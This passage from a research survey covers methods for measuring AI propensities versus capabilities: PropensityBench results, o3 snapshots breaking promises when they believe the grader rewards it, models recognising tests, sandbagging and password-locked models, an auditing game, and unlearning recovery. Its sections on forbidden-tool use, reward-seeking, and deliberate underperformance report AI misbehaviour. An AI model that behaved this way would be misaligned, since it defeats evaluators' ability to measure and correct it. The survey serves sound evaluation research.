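To try out the method, the researchers generated about 350 questions for each of four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect preferences. GPT-4.1 rated the band for each question on a scale from −3 to +3. Twelve models answered the questions with no special instructions, and again under seven instructions ranging from an absolute preference in one direction, through no preference, to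 an absolute preference in the other. For each set of answers, the researchers took the value of θ that made those answers most likely.

The estimates mostly followed the instructions. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, although a Nemotron model hardly responded to instructions about introversion (0.12). Without instructions, the models differed a lot. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the risk-seeking end of the scale. Telling it to have no systematic preference moved the estimate to +1.33, but the curve fitted those answers badly. A model's "default" propensity may therefore hold only for one system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message.

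As a harder test of the method, the researchers trained a forecasting program to predict which new questions a model would get right. One version used only ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, and others also used the question's propensity bands. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They used 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage. For models with neutral instructions, the average score was 0.673 with the ability ratings alone, 0.689 with ultracrepidarianism added, and 0.693 with all four propensities.

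They then tried six existing tests not designed around a propensity, including the SAT and LSAT. When the program had trained on other questions from the same tests, the propensity ratings made no clear difference (+0.0015). When it predicted results on a test it had not trained on, the ratings added 0.019, and the forecasts improved for ten of the twelve models.

These gains are small, and they come from describing the questions better, since the forecasts used each question's bands and not the model's estimated θ. The abstract also says that capabilities and propensities together predict better than either alone. The results support this only for the comparison with capabilities alone, because they include no forecast from propensities alone.

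In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions. The propensities include altruism, need for power, Machiavellianism and temporal discounting, which is the tendency to value a reward less the later it arrives. So far they have checked only that the materials are consistent, and have not used them to measure any model's propensities. When a language model rated the questions without seeing their intended bands, it matched both limits of the band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

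### Handing a model a dangerous tool

Dangerous behaviour is harder to test than a taste in cars, because a model that never helps to make a weapon may simply not know how. Its record then doesn't show what it would do once it learned. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving models the ability. Each model acts as an agent in a simulated workplace with software tools, one of which supposedly does something dangerous. Calling that tool takes almost no skill, since it needs no inputs, and nothing real happens.

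In each scenario, the model has a safe tool and a forbidden one that would finish the same job. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool is designed to return an error even when the model calls it correctly, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. Messages then increase the pressure on the model in up to twelve steps. For example, they may tighten a deadline, warn of financial losses, offer the model more power, or suggest that nobody is checking what it does.

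The benchmark has 979 scenarios in four areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which covers copying itself, gathering resources and evading control. Each scenario runs under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, and these are some of the results:

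| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe. Under full pressure, one uses the forbidden tool in about an eighth of tasks and the other in more than three quarters. Voudouris and colleagues expect a single rate to hide this kind of difference. When the researchers asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool, so the difference doesn't come from not knowing the rules.

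The last column shows the results of changing only the forbidden tool's name. The researchers renamed one tool from "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode" but kept its function and warnings the same. A new name doesn't make the job harder or increase the reward for finishing it, so it is neither a demand nor an incentive in the ordinary sense. Voudouris and colleagues allow that other kinds of context may matter, and a tool's name seems to be one.

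The rise under pressure may be partly due to the model having more chances to use the forbidden tool. It gets up to 12 turns before the pressure starts and up to 156 over a full run, and a single use counts against it. A control in which the safe tool kept failing but the messages stayed neutral would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of repeated failure. But the timing suggests that the pressure messages matter, since more than 90% of the forbidden calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after one.

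### Changing what a model believes

Even a full curve of behaviour against pressure does not show why a model behaves as it does. One model may keep its promises because its developers want it to, and another because it expects the grader, the automated process that rates its outputs, to reward honesty. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second model's tendency reward-seeking and tests for it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

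One way to measure a propensity starts with two copies of the same model. Researchers train one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite. They train the other on documents in which the two preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, not how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. Both copies then do the same task. If each does what its grader rewards according to the documents, the difference in their behavior measures how strongly the model follows the grader over the leadership.

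The researchers kept the grader's preference out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve it there or take it for a test. They included the leadership's preference because, in early trials that changed beliefs about only one party, models assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it.

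To check the method, they built three models, one loyal to the grader, one to users and one to OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the correct loyalty, although the model loyal to users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can then finish the job only by using it. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

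Both copies of the late snapshot faced the same task with the same demands, but they had learned different things about who wanted what, so the gap between them is good evidence about propensity, at least in retrained copies. Comparing two copies that had the same amount of training partly addresses the worry that retraining itself changed their behaviour, but the researchers didn't check broadly for other changes. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run. If the method found no gap in another model, that model might not be reward-seeking, or the documents could simply have failed to work. The researchers had to revise theirs many times to get reliable results.

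### Behaviour too rare to see

All of these tests measure behaviour that is common enough to count, but some of the behaviour that developers most want to rule out may be very rare. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 10,000 times and never sees it sabotage a user's work. If the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. At the usual 95% level of confidence, she can therefore rule out only rates higher than 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million uses would include about 3,000 acts of sabotage. To rule out any rate above one in ten million, she would need about 30 million clean runs.

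An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by recording more successes than luck would explain, but measuring a propensity requires estimating the rate itself. Even then, the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 100 prompts 100 times each would also produce 10,000 runs, but would provide little evidence about how the model behaves in situations those prompts don't cover.

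Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how the rate of a behaviour changes in conditions where an evaluator can safely observe it, then extrapolating the curve to conditions where she can't, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. For a rare behaviour, she might strengthen the incentives until it becomes common, then extrapolate back to ordinary use. This works only if she knows the curve's shape. In the results from Sehwag and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same score under full pressure, but without pressure one scored ten times as high as the other. An evaluator who had seen only the high-pressure results could not have told which model would score higher without pressure.

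### Models that recognise a test

More runs won't show how a model normally behaves if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues give selected examples of models noticing that a grader and a user want different things and treating the conflict as a test. In one, GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and wrote its code in the style the user wanted instead of the style the grader supposedly preferred. An evaluator who saw only the code would have counted it as evidence against reward-seeking.

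Models don't always write down such suspicions. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common as training went on. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

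Being aware of a grader during training isn't quite the same as recognising a safety test, and none of these findings shows how often models recognise one. But the o3 experiment suggests that recognising a test could change a model's behaviour a lot. The same late snapshot broke its promise 9% or 87% of the time, depending on what it had learned about the grader. If a model like that guessed that an honesty test rewarded honesty, its score could greatly overstate how honest it is elsewhere.

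The same doubt applies to the simulated tools of Sehwag and colleagues. The test's messages can escalate to near-bankruptcy or a deadline less than an hour away, which a model might find implausible. If it suspected a test, it might avoid the forbidden tool because it thought it was being watched, or use it freely because nothing real was at stake. The score could therefore be too low or too high. Capability scores can also be distorted, since a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

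### A model that gives up early

Some failures are hard to classify even when the model has not detected that it is being tested. Suppose a user asks a model to check 400 invoices against a list of payments. It checks the first 60 correctly and then reports that it has finished. The model may be unable to do the whole job, or it may be able but not inclined to. The length of the job could contribute to either problem, since a longer job involves more to keep track of, and a model whose training rewarded short answers may also be more inclined to stop.

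The evaluator can try to change one thing at a time. To change the incentive, she keeps the 400 invoices and tells the model that a partial check is worthless. If it then finishes with few mistakes, it could do the job all along and had a propensity to stop early. To change the demands, she gives it a running record of which invoices it has checked, so it has less to remember. If it finishes with the record but not with the warning, it was probably losing track. If it continues after the warning but makes many more mistakes after the 60th invoice, it lacks the ability to do the whole job reliably, whatever made it stop before. If nothing she tries gets it past the 60th invoice, she still can't tell whether it was unable to continue or disposed to stop.

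Some changes affect both what a model can do and what it is disposed to do. For example, a program that replies "continue" whenever the model stops prompts it to keep going, but also does a little of its planning. If the model finishes a task this way, it can do that task for users who have such a program.

More persistence isn't always better. A model that stops too soon leaves work undone, but one that never stops will keep trying when it should admit that it can't do the job safely. Sehwag and colleagues count giving up as good behaviour for this reason. In their tests, GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up at only 5% and used the forbidden tool far more often. Persistence therefore seems to fit the two-sided curve, though the band for a pile of invoices differs from the band for a task that can be finished only with a forbidden tool.

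## How a change in behaviour is mistaken for a lost capability

Suppose a developer takes a model that is good at long multiplication and trains it until it gets almost none of the 500 test problems right. The developer might then argue:

1. The model scored high on the test before the training.
2. It scores close to zero on the same test now.
3. Therefore the training removed its ability to multiply.

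The low score shows only that the model didn't multiply under the conditions of this test. To conclude that it can no longer multiply, the developer must also assume that the test still elicits everything the model can do. This assumption usually goes unstated.

Training can change how a model responds to a test as well as what it can do. A prompt that used to get the model's best work may now get a refusal, a guess, or an answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. This is easy to overlook when the model takes the same test before and after training, because it looks like a controlled comparison in which only the model's ability could have changed.

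*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which this argument leads to the wrong conclusion. The researchers invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, to control exactly what the model knew. They pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them, which it did with nearly 100% accuracy. Then they began teaching it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10%.

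To check whether the old facts were gone, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining could restore the way the model answered such questions, but it couldn't supply the answers to the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% for a copy taken at the end. Zheng and colleagues conclude that performance depends on both a model's knowledge and its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The new training had mostly disrupted the task alignment.

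### Facts that come back by themselves

A model sometimes recovers lost facts without being retrained on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. The model's recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training. After that, it declined slowly and permanently.

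They explain this with a much simpler network, in which a vector represents the subject of each fact:

k_i = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·e_i

Here μ is a component that all subjects share, e_i is particular to subject i, and α sets how much they share. Because every subject contains μ, a training step on one new fact also moves the network's internal state for every old one. To a first approximation, the state h for any old fact changes at the rate

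dh/dt = −α·δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. They move towards the kind of answer that is common among the new facts, and the answers for group A lose out. But the differences between the old states barely change. Even at the worst point, the network still ranked the correct answer to most group A questions above all the other answers of the same kind.

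Once the network has learned the new facts one by one, the common shift gets in the way of answering them, and training reverses it. Group A's answers then become available again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the lasting decline. When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, the network forgot gradually, without a collapse. An evaluator who tested the model only once, at the bottom of the collapse, could not have told from the score that most of the loss was temporary.

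### Rival explanations for a low score

A model that did well before training and does badly afterwards may have changed in at least five ways:

| Explanation | What the training did | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Taught the model to decline | The transcripts contain refusals, and rewording the request brings correct answers |
| Imitation of a weaker model | Taught the model to make a weaker model's mistakes | The errors resemble a weaker model's, and a few correct demonstrations bring a large jump on new problems |
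| Sensitivity to format | Changed which prompts and answer formats work | The score recovers when the evaluator changes the layout or accepts answers in another form |
| Blocked access | Left the ability in the weights but stopped ordinary prompts from reaching it | No prompt works, but brief training on different problems restores the score, or researchers can read the right answers from the model's internal activity |
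| Real loss | Damaged or erased what produced the ability | Restoring the ability takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it |

A change in format is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the training rewarded friendly, conversational replies, and the model now answers 2,847 × 3,016 with "roughly 8.6 million". The scoring program checks for 8,586,552 and marks the answer wrong, although the model might have given that number if the prompt had asked for an exact answer.

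*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) gives rough figures for the difference between blocked access and real loss. Blocked knowledge often returns after one to three passes through 50 to 100 examples, whereas lost knowledge requires extensive retraining on the full data. Both can happen in the same model, as they did in the experiment by Palit and colleagues, so an evaluator may have to estimate how much of the fall in performance each explains.

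A model that scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test must know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. But a model that is holding back may not score that low. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers told small models to underperform. None scored significantly below chance in any of the 12 cases tested. One model, Llama-3-8B, mostly followed the instruction by favouring certain positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Someone looking only at its accuracy could have concluded that it didn't know the answers.

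### Why preference training makes the mistake likely

Preference training works on a model's outputs, and its most common methods give the model no particular reason to lose an ability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular example. It trains directly on pairs of texts, without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

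L = −log σ( β·log[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β·log[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to text y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the rejected text 100 times less likely brings the loss down to about 0.49. It comes down by the same amount whether the model has forgotten how to write such text or has only become less likely to write it.

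Making a model less likely to write something usually takes a smaller change than removing its ability to write it. Preference training also commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because developers want to keep everything else it learned in pretraining. Developers often test the result on the same kind of request used in training, where a change in propensity will look most like a lost capability.

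Before researchers studied how preference training changes a model internally, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what ordinary fine-tuning does to an existing skill. They pretrained small models to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get every answer right by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

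This seems to be roughly what the models did. Their accuracy at counting a's fell quickly, but when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it recovered and accuracy on the new task fell. A simple classifier, or probe, could often still read the number of a's from the models' internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper", a thin layer of changes over an ability that is still there.

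The researchers also tried to delete a more natural skill by fine-tuning story-writing models not to include plot twists. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same as a comparison model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the comparison model 31%. The models were small, though, and fine-tuning didn't always add just a thin wrapper. Probes recovered less of the old skill when the researchers used a higher learning rate and a task that made little real use of that skill.

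### Looking inside a model after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked the same question about DPO. They trained GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer inoffensive continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

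Lee and colleagues looked at the model's neurons to see what had changed. Each neuron in the layers they studied has a key vector and a value vector. When the model's internal state points in a similar direction to the key, the neuron becomes active and adds a multiple of the value vector to that state, which makes some words more likely to come next. The researchers found 128 neurons whose value vectors pushed most strongly in a toxic direction. DPO had hardly changed these neurons' vectors or the model's other weights. But small changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so these neurons were less active. The researchers describe the model as having learned to "bypass" them.

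They then multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which made those neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, so the parts that could produce toxic text were still in the model.

Later research showed that bypassing these neurons was only a small part of the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO and set the activity of their 256 most toxic neurons to post-DPO levels. This reproduced about 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2-medium and 2.5% to 17% in the other three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the toxic neurons alone lowered it only to 0.488.

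The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Roughly half of these shifts moved the model towards toxic text, but the other half, which moved it away, outweighed them. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts in four groups of neurons that reduced toxicity, they got most or all of DPO's effect in every model.

The two results are compatible. Making seven neurons far more sensitive shows that they can produce toxic text, but not that the toxic text stopped because they became inactive. The revised explanation also leaves the original machinery almost unchanged, which matters more for the question of lost capabilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that harmful capabilities from pretraining are "merely thinly masked", and that small disruptions almost anywhere in the model could bring them back. Toxicity is an easy case, however, since insults take little skill. A skill that requires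 a long chain of steps, such as multiplication, might be easier to damage by accident.

Newer work suggests that different methods of preference training can have different internal effects. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three small models and tested how easily a probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. PPO and SimPO made little difference. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to tell apart, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to tell apart in two of the models.

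In one case the model may really have lost capability. After ORPO, Llama's average on a general conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and its mathematics score fell from 8.25 to 2.75. ORPO barely changed the average score of another model, SmolLM. A fall across every kind of task looks more like damage than a learned reluctance, but Sinha and colleagues point out that the scores alone can't show what went wrong inside the model.

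People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a higher score after training means the model has gained a new capability. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied reinforcement learning that improves reasoning. When the researchers gave a base model the opening words of a trained model's reasoning, the base model continued in a similar way and did significantly better. They conclude that the training partly activates reasoning the base model could already do.

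### Password-locked models

When a little training restores an ability, a sceptic can always ask whether the training taught it again. Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models to settle this. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could therefore measure what the model was able to do by including the password, then try to recover that performance without it and compare the two scores.

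| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of good demonstrations | Result of training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B, code version | GPT-4 | Close to full performance, after very few demonstrations |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B, mathematics version | GPT-4 | Close to full performance, after very few demonstrations |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B, code version | Reference explanations | Fast improvement, but well short of full performance |
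| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Correct answers | Most of the performance, after a few hundred demonstrations |

On the tasks with long answers, training many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test needed far more demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter carries much less information than a whole solution and is easier to memorise. On the code explanations, the model probably fell short because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model it had originally learned from, it got very close to full performance.

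Training on some problems also tended to restore performance on others. For example, demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the rest, even when each area had its own password. The improvement carried over less evenly on the multiple-choice test.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their true level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. In those cases, an evaluator would have reported a real improvement but still underestimated the model. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem will get worse if models surpass the people who write the demonstrations.

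If an evaluator has no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer, she can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the researchers sampled answers from the locked model, trained it on the best tenth, and repeated this. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations. It worked badly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward.

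These models had all acquired their abilities before the lock, which could have made the lock unusually superficial. So the researchers also trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

### Models that underperform in tests

Locked models are also a stand-in for sandbagging, in which a model hides its real ability during a test. A model might sandbag because it has learned what a high score would lead to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed after a prompt led them to believe that showing high capability would result in unlearning or shutdown. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail safety tests.

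Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer could accidentally cause a model to underperform. Shallow unlearning might hide a dangerous capability without removing it. Training a model not to refuse might replace open refusals with deliberately weak answers. In either case, a developer who relied on the low score would mistake a side effect of their own training for a lost capability.

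Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators can tell the difference. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked and sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability, on at least one test. The other three were honest. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them. To classify a model correctly, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a model that sandbagged, and no more than 50% to an honest one.

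In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. These were its probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was doing | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tests | 25% | 96% |
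| Oak | Underperforming on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Performing honestly | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Performing honestly | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Performing honestly | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team's probabilities may be more extreme than its real opinions, because the scoring rules rewarded confidence, but the direction of the errors is clear. Probes for deception had flagged Cedar, but they also gave false alarms on other models, and the team didn't trust them enough.

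Training helped much more than prompting. The blue team repeatedly trained Cedar on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and a demonstration from one test also improved its results on others, which is why the team changed its mind. The new scores were higher than those Cedar got with its password, though the blue team couldn't make that comparison because it didn't have the password. Training the models to stop refusing didn't improve any scores, because Cedar and Oak weren't refusing.

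Oak underperformed only on a cybersecurity test that involved finding hidden pieces of text in a computer system. The blue team ran out of time to train it on a demonstration from that test. It used demonstrations from other tests instead, saw no improvement on the cybersecurity test, and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration from the cybersecurity test, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. For both underperforming models, one correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance, as long as it came from the test on which the model was underperforming.

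### Why a higher score doesn't prove concealment

Honest models also improved after training on one demonstration, so the blue team could not identify sandbagging simply by training every model and flagging those with large gains. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. A small reference model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, even when the demonstration came from a coding test.

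Such a rise can have several innocent causes. A demonstration may show an honest model what kind of answer the test requires, or a better way to work through the problem. It may also reveal the answer. On a tic-tac-toe test, most models jumped to nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating the game it had seen. The blue team also kept the version from the point in training with the largest improvement, which could make some chance gains look meaningful.

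Even when a model is sandbagging, the rise in its score can overstate how much it was hiding. Oak's password raised its cybersecurity score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point rise must have come from something other than undoing the concealment.

Expectations can add to the problem. Yew was an ordinary small model that did badly because it wasn't very capable. The blue team expected the models in the game to be stronger than the reference model, so it found Yew's weak performance suspicious and was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging. An evaluator who has learned to distrust low scores can make the opposite mistake and see a hidden capability where there isn't one.

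An evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is can train every model on good demonstrations and use the higher score, whatever caused the rise. Taylor and colleagues recommend roughly this for now, because removing sandbagging proved easier than detecting it. The cause matters more if the developer wants to know whether the model, or someone who trained it, was trying to deceive them.

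The game involved one blue team and only a few models, so it can't show how often such methods would succeed elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues also caution that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal. A locked model follows a fixed rule about when to do badly, whereas a model with a goal might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training, then go back to underperforming. It might also avoid ever giving a good answer during reinforcement learning, leaving nothing to reward, as happened by accident with the locked mathematics model.

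Some researchers are now building test models that come closer to this. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a set-up in which the prompt gives a model the goal of helping as many users as possible and warns that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that stop it from pursuing that goal. This gives the model a reason to underperform, in place of a password. Evaluators still have to find good demonstrations for such models to learn from. That may be impossible for open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to supply a correct answer.

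## What it takes to show that a capability has been removed

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop doing long multiplication, and an evaluator then brings its score back up with 300 solved problems. The model may have been able to multiply all along, or it may have relearned the method from those problems. Even a capable model that had never learned long multiplication might pick it up quickly, since it can already add, multiply single digits and follow a written method. The evaluator can't interpret the result until she knows how many problems such a model would have needed.

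The natural way to define removal is therefore by comparison. A developer has removed a capability if the treated model regains it no more quickly than a similar model that never had it. If C_treated is the amount of training that brings the treated model up to some chosen score, and C_untaught is the amount that brings the untaught model to the same score, the evaluator looks at the ratio

r = C_treated / C_untaught

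Suppose the treated model needs 300 training problems to regain the ability, and let r be 300 divided by the number an untaught model needs to learn it. If the untaught model needs 30,000 problems, r is 0.01, and the developer has only suppressed the ability. If it needs 320, r is about 0.94, and the treated model had almost no head start.

The untaught model has to resemble the treated one in everything except the capability. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show that a blank network can be a misleading comparison. They trained language models on chess games written as lists of moves, but switched off the training signal whenever the player to move was in check. Replies to check still appeared in the models' input, but the models were never trained to predict them. When the researchers switched the signal back on, these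 models reached a chosen standard with less than 1% of the data that a blank network of the same size needed, or 3% to 8% if the figure includes a short warm-up on other positions. An evaluator who compared them with a blank network might have concluded that they had a hidden skill, even though they had never been trained on it.

Marosi and Antal also made the comparison that the definition requires. They took models that had learned to reply to check and tried to remove the skill in several ways. One was to withdraw the training signal and let the skill fade. Another was gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the unwanted outputs less likely. A third was representation misdirection, or RMU, which pushes a model's internal activity in a random direction when it processes the unwanted material. Starting from the same score, untaught models needed 5 to 20 times as much data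 to learn the skill as the treated models did, so r was between 0.05 and 0.2. By this standard, none of these methods had removed the skill.

Among models trained on written descriptions of molecules, those never taught where rings of atoms close needed 4 to 11 times as much data to learn this as the treated models did. For subject–verb agreement in English text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7. But the treatments never brought that skill down to the level of untaught models, so the small ratio is weak evidence of removal.

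### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Training a model that was never taught the capability usually means repeating the pretraining, which few evaluators can afford. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this for factual knowledge in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrain the treated model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then test it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The retraining can make hidden answers usable again but can't teach them to the model, which is why Zheng and colleagues later used the same design with their invented people.

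They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, would the model's weights now be predictably different? If so, they still contain information about the answer. Unlearning has removed the information only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the test facts as a rough substitute.

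Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers knowledge related to dangerous weapons. The researchers unlearned the facts, written as plain sentences, using gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, training on wrong answers, or RMU. They then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test.

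To measure how much of the capability returns, Deeb and Roger retrain the treated model and the original model in the same way, then divide the treated model's accuracy by the original's. Retraining the original too accounts for any general improvement at answering multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the original model answers 126 of the 157 test questions correctly (80%). After unlearning, it answers 47 correctly (30%), and after retraining, 113 (72%). The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. With four options per question, guessing would give about 39 correct answers, and luck would rarely add more than about 10. Most of the 113 correct answers must therefore come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

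Even complete removal wouldn't bring the recovery rate to zero, because guessing alone gives 25/80, or about 31%. Subtracting these 25 points from both scores gives a recovery rate of 47/55, or 85%.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate, uncorrected for guessing, was at least 88% for all three methods in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

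The results differed for facts learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people, then used unlearning methods to try to remove them. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Those lower scores may be little better than guessing, since a model that had never seen these birth years scored 31.2% after the same retraining. Tests on facts added by fine-tuning can therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

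The design doesn't work for skills, because retraining a model on 628 solved multiplications and testing it on another 157 would also teach it the method. For multiplication, an evaluator still needs the model that was never taught to multiply.

### Identical outputs, different capabilities

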